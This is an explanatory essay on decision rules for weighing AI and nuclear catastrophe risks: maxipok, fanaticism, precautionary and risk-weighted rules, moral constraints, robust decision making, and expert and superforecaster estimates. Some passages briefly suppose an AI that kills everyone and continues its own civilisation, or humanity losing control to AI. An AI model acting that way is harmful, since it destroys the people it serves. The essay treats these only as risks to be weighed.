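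Another argument is that value has an upper limit that humanity could reach fairly easily. A hundred billion happy people living in peace on a restored Earth might seem nearly as good as a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi agree that few people would risk extinction for something better. But they think it much less plausible that badness has a limit, because ten times as many beings in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, a small chance of suffering on an enormous scale could outweigh every good future, and human survival could have negative expected value. Someone who accepted this might favour extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

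The third argument is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Any future that failed to use its resources in the best way would then be almost worthless by comparison. There is some evidence for this from a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences. More than half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next. Studies of perception provide evidence against it, because sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi don't take a side, but they point out that different groups might control different parts of space, with only some of them putting resources to the best use. The value of the whole could then fall anywhere between almost worthless and the best possible.

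MacAskill and Assadi add that people should be uncertain about all of this. If a planner gives some weight to both a theory with two sharply separate groups of futures and a theory with a continuous range, their overall expectations will usually include many futures in between. The exception is when the stakes are far higher if the two-group theory is true. MacAskill and Assadi accept that some ways of comparing moral theories have this result, but they reject those methods partly because even more extreme theories would then dominate in turn.

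#### Would lesser changes last?

A defender of maxipok can drop the claim about two groups and argue that only an existential catastrophe has permanent effects. Dictatorships fall and countries recover from wars, so the differences between surviving futures might eventually disappear. In the planner's example, d would then be close to zero and the halt would keep its advantage.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could make political arrangements permanent. People could have an AI system enforce a constitution, and the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. The division of space between groups could also be permanent if each group could easily defend its own star systems. MacAskill and Assadi think such permanence is at least as likely this century as extinction, though they don't derive either probability from a model.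 A planner who thinks it unlikely has less reason to depart from maxipok.

They also argue that if all lesser changes did fade, the rule to follow, instead of maxipok, would be to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. An AI that killed everyone and carried on its own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so people who want to prevent human extinction would be uncomfortable falling back on it.

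To replace maxipok, they propose that people who want to benefit the long-term future should work on any decision that could change its expected value by at least 0.1%. Nuclear war would then count in its own right. The 22 extra percentage points of war risk under the halt would pass the threshold if a war permanently lowered the value of the future by as little as 0.5%.

A reader who commented on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, thought maxipok's main problem was that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI might reduce it, but so might continuing to develop AI in the hope of solving alignment before malicious people build a dangerous system. This is a serious difficulty, but it affects expected loss and the 0.1% threshold just as much, since they, like maxipok, require the probability of each outcome under each policy.

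### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Maxipok and expected loss face a further objection when the stakes become very large. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, but still concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying his figures gives about 10³⁰ lives, more than the 10²⁰ he claimed.

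With stakes this high, there is no longer any limit to the harm the planner would accept in exchange for a lower risk of extinction. Suppose that a policy made a war with 2 billion deaths almost certain but reduced the risk of extinction by a billionth of one percentage point. If extinction meant the loss of 10⁵⁰ expected lives, the reduction would save 10³⁹ expected lives, and the policy would easily have the lower expected loss.

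#### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid conclusions of this kind. In their story, God offers a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering new exchanges. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only a thousandth of its current value, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

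Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for judging uncertain options must have at least one of three unattractive features.

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- A timid theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large improvement in order to avoid a tiny decrease in the probability of success.
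- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory is not timid, then for each small decrease in probability, some increase in the payoff is large enough to compensate. A finite number of such steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If "better than" carries over from each step to the next, the last option is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

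Whether someone who maximises expected value would give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a much larger one depends on whether value has an upper limit. If it has none, then for any probability p above zero, some prize is worth more than 1/p times the certain good, and a chance p of that prize has the higher expected value.

The same problem arises with losses, and this version matters most to the planner. A reckless planner would accept the certainty of nuclear war to remove any chance, however small, of a sufficiently vast catastrophe. A timid planner might refuse to make a possible catastrophe enormously smaller if doing so also made catastrophe very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that timidity may be even harder to defend for losses, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

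#### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion, which it calls fanaticism. In its main example, a donor has $2,000 and can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research goes against his own intuition, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

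People who reject fanaticism must at some point turn down an offer like the devil's, even though the next exchange still looks excellent. They must also either give inconsistent answers to two choices with the same structure or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects. Their rankings must depend on remote events that nobody can change. If value has an upper limit, for example, the worth of saving a life today depends on how much good already exists, so a planner might have to ask how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In many cases, people who reject fanaticism would also have to refuse a gamble while knowing that they would accept it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

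Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. He cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false positive was one in a hundred or one in a million. In other studies, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. The planner's halt carries a 1% risk of extinction, so these mistakes can matter at probabilities far from tiny. The studies weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they are also a reason to distrust a planner who claims to know that a policy lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰.

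#### Ignoring small probabilities

Tarsney argues that the obvious solution, ignoring any probability below some threshold, does not apply to most real decisions, because the probabilities in them are moderate and only the difference between them is small. For example, funding a particular project might very slightly reduce a substantial risk of extinction.

He illustrates the point with a choice that looks like this when the difference is set at 0.2 percentage points:

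| Option | Result in state 1 (49.9%) | Result in state 2 (50.1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a small certain gain | 1,001 | 1 | 500 |
| Improve the odds of the large gain | 0 | 1,000 | 501 |

Each state has a probability of about one half, so there is no small probability to ignore. The choice is between adding 1 point to every result and raising the chance of a prize of 1,000 from 49.9% to 50.1%. With a larger prize and a smaller difference in probability, the second option would look as fanatical as Wilkinson's research project.

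Tarsney proves that people can't consistently refuse all such bargains without giving up at least one of three plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal version of the idea that people should not choose an option that is worse however things turn out. He also shows that the two standard remedies, limiting how much value can count and ignoring the least likely outcomes, can still let vast stakes dominate in cases like the one in the table. He thinks people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should hold that rationality requires neither accepting nor refusing such bargains, which would leave a planner free to have no settled ranking in extreme cases.

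The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas. He argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. On this view, the planner could use expected loss to compare the three policies but refuse to apply it to 10⁵² digital lives.

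The three policies don't raise the problem in its extreme form. Their probabilities of extinction run from 1% to 10%, and the break-even loss of 11 billion is only 3 billion more than the number of people alive. A planner can therefore prefer the halt without being a fanatic, and rejecting fanaticism isn't enough to justify the slowdown. It is hard to decide how far above 11 billion the formula can still be trusted. No natural threshold separates high probabilities from low ones, which is part of why Beckstead and Thomas built their puzzle on probabilities. A planner who stops following the formula at some point therefore has to choose that point and defend it.

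## Rules that give special weight to the worst outcomes or forbid some choices

A planner who distrusts the expected-loss formula can start with a different rule. Some rules give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Others forbid certain acts even if the expected results are good. The choice between the race, the enforced halt and the negotiated slowdown depends heavily on which rule the planner uses.

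### Maximin and catastrophic precaution

Maximin is the simplest worst-case rule. A planner who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without considering how likely any outcome is.

Maximin cannot rank the three policies, because all of them allow extinction and a 1% chance counts the same as a 10% chance. But if the halt cut the chance of extinction from 1% to zero, maximin would favour it even if it made nuclear war 99% likely, since the worst outcome would then be a war that people survive.

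The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was usually irrational but right for one special decision, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, identify four features of that decision:

- there are two well-defined alternatives;
- people know almost nothing about how likely they are to end up in the worst position;
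- the worst position is acceptable under one alternative and catastrophic under the other;
- nobody can reverse the decision.

Maximin is hard to fault in these conditions, because people could lose everything if they choose the second alternative, and they have no probabilities to justify the gamble.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's reasoning to public policy and called the result the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle". Under principles of this kind, people who are uncertain about a realistically possible catastrophe must not risk it if they can avoid it by giving up relatively little. The principles are limited to realistic possibilities because someone with enough imagination could link almost any action, including a precaution, to a disaster.

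In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a related principle on three other grounds. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Neither point would change the planner's ranking, because the planner has already calculated the expected losses, and the risk of unjustified delay is a reason to act sooner on whichever policy is best. The third ground, the difference between known and unknown probabilities, could change the ranking.

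AI may well be a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* mentions it as a possible example. If it is, the planner's percentages would be little more than guesses, and Rawls's second condition would roughly hold. The third condition would still fail, because none of the three policies has an acceptable worst outcome.

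*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) makes the main objection to precautionary rules, arguing that the strongest versions forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. Steigleder and colleagues make a similar criticism of arguments about climate change. They argue that measures against warming may carry catastrophic risks of their own, that nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like, and that no single decision-maker can choose one. A government can't choose a worldwide halt to AI development either. It can propose a treaty or threaten an attack, but the result depends on how other governments respond.

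Defenders can reply that the principle applies only when its conditions hold. If a hotline between military commands would cheaply make an accidental nuclear war less likely, a government can install one without estimating the probability of war. This is a sensible use of precaution, but it does not settle the choice between the three policies. A planner who wanted to put the worst outcome first and still choose a policy could minimise the probability of extinction and consider war only to break ties. That rule selects the halt, for the same reason that maxipok does.

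### Risk-weighted expected utility

A less extreme approach uses probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50, but choosing the first seems rational.

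The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. It uses a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. For an option with three outcomes, ordered from the worst (u₁) to the best (u₃), the formula is:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so the birdwatcher would value the second reserve at 25 species.

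The theory also fits the Allais paradox, which Mogensen (2024) describes in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. People tend to prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility can't explain both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are not the same, since someone who gives up a certain $1 million and wins nothing will also feel regret.

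In the planner's example, the utilities are −E for extinction, −2 for nuclear war and 0 for everything else, in billions of deaths. With r(p) = p²:

- Halt: −E + 0.99² × (E − 2) + 0.72² × 2 = −0.0199E − 0.923
- Slowdown: −E + 0.95² × (E − 2) + 0.90² × 2 = −0.0975E − 0.185

The two are equal when E is about 9.5, so the break-even loss falls from 11 billion deaths to 9.5 billion. Racing is still worse than the slowdown.

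A more risk-averse planner is more willing to accept a 27% chance of nuclear war because risk aversion adds the most weight to the worst outcome, which here is extinction. It also adds weight to war, but less.

The effect is fairly small. According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that someone can reasonably care at most about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. A risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ reaches this limit when k is about 2.6, which gives a break-even loss of about 8.8 billion. A planner who counted only the 8 billion people now alive would therefore still choose the slowdown. Whether the planner counts future generations matters more to this decision than how risk-averse the planner is.

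### Can risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew applied Buchak's theory to four futures, including one worse than extinction. He measured their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

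A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through a painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value, adding about a billion happy years in expectation.

With r(p) = p¹·⁵, the ranking reverses. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its probability raised to the power 1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future is the worst, and its weight rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although the happy one is a hundred times more likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and with these weights the harm exceeds the benefit. A birdwatcher with this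 risk function would value an even chance of seeing 100 species as much as seeing about 35 for certain, and Pettigrew considers that only moderately risk-averse.

Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. In one example, a mountaineer roped to other climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If she falls, they all fall, and she has no time to consult them. Five of the eight climbers would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak holds that people choosing for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the other person was that cautious would determine the choice. He would instead combine everyone's attitudes and give the cautious ones extra weight. Since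 most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a risk-neutral donor might have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to do this. He notes that many readers will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong, and writes of the overall lesson, "I confess, I don't know."

Pettigrew's result is consistent with the planner's. Risk aversion favours avoiding extinction in the planner's example, where no listed outcome is worse, but favours extinction in Pettigrew's, where a miserable future is worse. Someone who appeals to caution about AI therefore has to say which outcome is worst.

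#### Better ways to avoid a terrible future

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that even a very risk-averse donor has better options than extinction. The donor could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. At any level of risk aversion, shifting probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They also doubt that humanity would ever end itself voluntarily, and a violent attempt could fail and make a miserable future more likely.

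This is a strong practical reply, but it depends on how much each kind of work achieves. Pettigrew considered a version in which both charities also spend money on improving the futures that people survive. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead, but with an exponent of 2, it does so only if the donations shift very heavily towards improving the future.

#### Whose attitude to risk counts?

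Mogensen objects to how Pettigrew takes account of other people's caution. He imagines two equally wealthy people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the preferences in the Allais paradox. Someone has to choose a gamble for them, and a random draw from 100 tickets decides the result.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1m | $1m |
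| Gamble F: Afryea | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Both prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F give out the same amounts and differ only in who gets them. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome before applying the risk function, so his method treats E and F as equally good. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires first judging each person's prospects by that person's own attitude, and then combining the results.

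That order can't deal with extinction. Most of the people in the long futures would never exist if humanity died out. Mogensen thinks someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so there is no way to calculate that person's risk-weighted prospects. Pettigrew replies that donors need to justify only their choice of risk function to the people affected, not every decision they make with it. Mogensen doubts that this shows much respect for Afryea and Beom-seok if the donor can still choose the gamble neither of them wants.

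Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except when acting as their elected representative or legal proxy. That exception covers a government planner, at least for the country's own citizens. It is harder to apply to future generations, because a policy can change who is born and how cautious they are. In one of their examples, a person can have a child early, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or have a different child later, who is certain to be satisfied. The early child would grow up to be cautious, which favors waiting, while the later child would grow up to love risk, which favors the gamble. Either choice is therefore wrong by the standards of the child who is born.

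### Duties not to cause or risk a war

Under the rules described so far, the choice of policy depends only on the possible outcomes and how likely they are. Many people think it also matters how an outcome comes about. A government can cause a war by attacking another country, risk one by doing something that might provoke a rival, or fail to prevent one that others start. A common view is that causing a war is much worse than failing to prevent one, even if the same number of people die.

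A moral constraint is a rule against some kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have better results. The usual argument for constraints appeals to cases. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five, even though more people would live. Like that patient, the citizens of a country that refuses to stop developing AI have not agreed to die to make everyone else safer.

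A constraint could greatly change the planner's calculation. Suppose 20 of the halt's 27 percentage points of war risk come from wars that the planner's own country would start by bombing data centres abroad. If the planner counts deaths the country causes as twice as bad as other deaths, the break-even loss rises from 11 billion to 21 billion, and the halt becomes much harder to justify.

However, if the slowdown's 5% risk of extinction comes from AI that the planner's country builds, the country would be causing those deaths too. If the halt's remaining 1% comes from someone else's secret project, doubling the weight of all the harm the country causes would put the break-even loss at about 9.3 billion, making the halt easier to justify than before. The difference between causing and allowing harm therefore doesn't favour either policy until someone has decided who would be responsible for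 each catastrophe.

#### Small chances of harm

It is also unclear how a ban on killing applies to a small chance of killing. If the ban covers every such chance, it forbids driving a car and all three of the planner's policies. Steigleder and colleagues note that rights-based theories of risk tend to prohibit too much in this way.

One solution is to forbid only risks above some threshold, such as a 2% chance of war. But a government could then take 16 steps, each with an independent 2% chance, and reach a total risk of about 28%. It could instead apply the threshold to the whole plan, but someone would have to decide where one plan ends and the next begins. Another solution is to weight the constraint in proportion to the probability of harm. This avoids both problems, but it turns the ban into an extra penalty, like the doubled deaths above, which a large enough benefit can always outweigh.

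The number of people at risk makes this harder. If deaths in a nuclear war were spread evenly across the world's population, each person would have a 6.25% chance of being killed under the slowdown and a 7.75% chance under the halt. The 1.5-point difference may seem minor to any one person, but across 8 billion people it amounts to 120 million expected deaths. Francis, in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks how to handle risk if many fairly serious harms can outweigh a very serious one but no number of trivial harms can. A small chance of death is trivial if people judge it by its probability, but not if they judge it by the death that could result.

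#### Consent and extreme stakes

Consent may separate the policies more clearly. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the mountaineer should turn back because people have a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to others who haven't agreed to them. They claim only that this duty explains common intuitions better than Pettigrew's account does, not that it exists. For example, it explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Governments that sign a negotiated slowdown have agreed to it, whereas an enforced halt is imposed on governments that refused. This favours the slowdown, but not decisively, because the signatories can't consent for countries that stayed out.

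A more basic objection is that an absolute constraint could require a government to let everyone die. If only an attack on a data centre could prevent an almost certain extinction, most people would probably permit the attack. Many defenders of constraints accept this and hold that a constraint gives way when the stakes are high enough, but they disagree about how high. It is far from obvious that removing 4 percentage points of extinction risk, as the halt does, would justify an exception.

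### Testing policies against many futures

A planner who doesn't trust the probabilities can start with the policies and look for the conditions in which each would fail. This is the idea behind robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", when people don't know the probabilities, or can't agree on them or on how the world works.

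An analysis usually has four steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the policies to test, the uncertain factors, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. Analysts search the results for the cases in which a policy fails, and identify the few factors that those cases have in common.
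4. They compare the policies, revise them to deal with the failures, and run the tests again.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with using models to describe a single best-estimate future, which is close to building a strategy around the most probable scenario. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios serve a similar purpose on a much smaller scale.

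The planner can try a very small version with two uncertain factors, how hard AI is to control and whether rivals resist an enforced halt. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2% for racing and 1% for the slowdown if AI is easier to control, and 20% and 10% if it is harder. The enforced halt has a 10% chance of causing war if rivals give way and a 50% chance if they resist. Everything else stays as before, and extinction counts as 8 billion deaths.

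Analysts often compare policies by their regret. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of course slides, defines the regret of an action in a given state of the world as the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available action. In billions of expected deaths, the regrets are:

| Future | Race | Halt | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI easier to control, rivals give way | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AI harder to control, rivals give way | 1.52 | 0 | 0.62 |
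| AI easier to control, rivals resist | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| AI harder to control, rivals resist | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0 |

The slowdown is the most robust of the three policies by this measure because its largest regret is the smallest. It does badly only if AI is hard to control and rivals would have accepted a halt. This suggests a better policy that ranking the original three would not have revealed, which is to negotiate a slowdown, watch for evidence on both conditions, and press for a halt if both seem to hold.

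The table treats all four futures alike, so an improbable one could decide the result. Analysts can address this by bringing probabilities back in at the end. Suppose there is an even chance that rivals resist, whether or not AI is hard to control. The halt then has a lower expected loss than the slowdown only if the chance that AI is hard to control is above 69%. People who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree on whether it is above 69%.

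Work on applying these methods to AI still seems to consist mainly of proposals. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues that methods for deep uncertainty suit AI policy, partly because it involves both social and technical systems. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* welcomes the growing interest in modelling AI scenarios but finds most of the results more illustrative than comprehensive. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy. A full analysis would need a model of how each policy affects the chances of war and extinction. A water utility can test its plans with models based on decades of rainfall records, but there is no comparable record for a race to build superintelligence.

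The method still requires moral judgement. The planner's table counts only deaths among people now alive. If extinction counted as 20 billion deaths, to include some of the loss of future generations, the slowdown's largest regret would rise from 0.62 to 1.70, while the halt's would stay at 0.90. The halt would become the most robust policy, and the 69% threshold would fall to 28%, even though the facts about AI and other countries had not changed.

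The definition of failure has a similar effect. If a policy fails whenever it leads to more than 1 billion expected deaths, the slowdown passes in all four futures and the halt fails in two. If the limit is 500 million, each fails in two. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision-makers and the public to work through such analyses together. That would give more people a say in where to set the limit, but they would still have to choose one.

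## How likely the catastrophes are: forecasts and scenario models

Planners can replace the fictional percentages with estimates from two kinds of research. Some researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely a nuclear or AI catastrophe is. Others have built models that split a catastrophe into steps, so that people can judge the likelihood of each step separately.

### The 2022 tournament

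The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on short-range forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the final median forecasts for nuclear weapons, and Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives those for AI.

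| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert samples were small, with 13 people for nuclear weapons and about 30 for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from all causes combined by 2100, and superforecasters gave 9%.

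On these figures, the most likely future has no catastrophe. A planner who prepared only for that future would therefore be more likely to overlook a nuclear war than to assume one will happen.

The superforecasters' figures also show how a ranking can depend on the size of the disaster. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Suppose that extinction kills 8 billion people and that every lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the minimum that counts. Expected deaths by 2100 are then:

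- Nuclear: 0.074% × 8 billion + 3.926% × 0.8 billion = 37 million
- AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 0.8 billion = 44 million

AI has the higher expected loss even if we count extinction as only 8 billion deaths and ignore future generations. But the order reverses if a typical lesser catastrophe kills more than about 1.1 billion people, and the forecasters didn't estimate how many it would kill.

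Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. For nuclear weapons the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, and for AI it is 18% and 25%. In the planner's example, maxipok favoured the halt as long as a nuclear war had less than about an 18% chance of being an existential catastrophe, and both nuclear figures are well below that. However, a collapse that left a million people with no hope of rebuilding would also be existential, and the tournament did not count it as extinction.

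### Forecasting events that have never happened

Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Most participants who discussed the base rate for a nuclear catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, put it at zero. Some used the rule of three, which says that if something has not happened in n years, its annual probability is probably below 3/n. With 77 years of evidence, the limit is 3.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95%, so the record alone can't rule out a high risk. Other participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

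Forecasters have even less history to work from on AI. The tournament included short-range questions about AI, and by 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The forecasts of AI risk were made in the same months as these, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

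The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so giving more weight to those who did best would probably change the overall estimate little. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so expertise didn't help much. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer medians to the views of any one authority.

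The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good long-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other participants will say. Those who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 3% overall but 0.24% in the top fifth, a group of only five people. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have often discussed forecasts with one another. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they are better at predicting what will happen.

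Neither the tournament nor a follow-up project brought the two camps together on AI. In the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it looked for questions that would settle their disagreement. Their estimates of the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed about 20 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to the best short-term question they found would, on average, close the gap by about one point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of some kind of severe harm at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon such harm could happen.

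Prominent individuals disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Some people use the term to mean extinction, and others use it to mean that humanity loses control of society. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but said that anyone who gives a figure is "just making a wild guess".

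### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used a much lower death toll. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. The median answer was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. The planner's first list of scenarios included a 40% chance of nuclear war within twenty years, far higher than any of these estimates.

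This study's forecasts seem inconsistent with the tournament's. An event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the lower toll must be at least as likely as the higher one over the same period. Yet superforecasters in 2022 gave the higher toll a 1.83% chance by 2050, while superforecasters in 2024 gave the lower toll a 1% chance by 2045, which is less likely even after allowing for the shorter period. The groups were different and two years had passed, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. But a planner who used these medians to calculate expected losses would be relying on forecasts that barely distinguish between minimum death tolls that differ by a factor of 80.

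#### What would change the risk

Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, to about 10%. If the overall risk is 5%, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.3% = 5%

A violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave it only a 5% chance. By the same calculation, the risk without that conflict would be about 4.5%. Preventing an invasion of Taiwan would therefore reduce the risk more than preventing the more dangerous Russia-NATO conflict, if the invasion would cause the extra risk and not just be a sign of it. These calculations are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

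Unusually for such a study, participants also estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to adopt each one with and without $500 million to promote it. The two most popular policies were a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, and "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake. The median answers are enough to estimate what the money would buy, counting only the minimum of 10 million deaths.

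| Policy and group | Cut in risk if adopted | Extra chance of adoption for $500 million | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network, experts | 1.25 points | 10 points | 12,500 |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 1 point | 15 points | 15,000 |
| Crisis network, superforecasters | 0.15 points | 8 points | 1,200 |
| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 0.1 points | 3 points | 300 |

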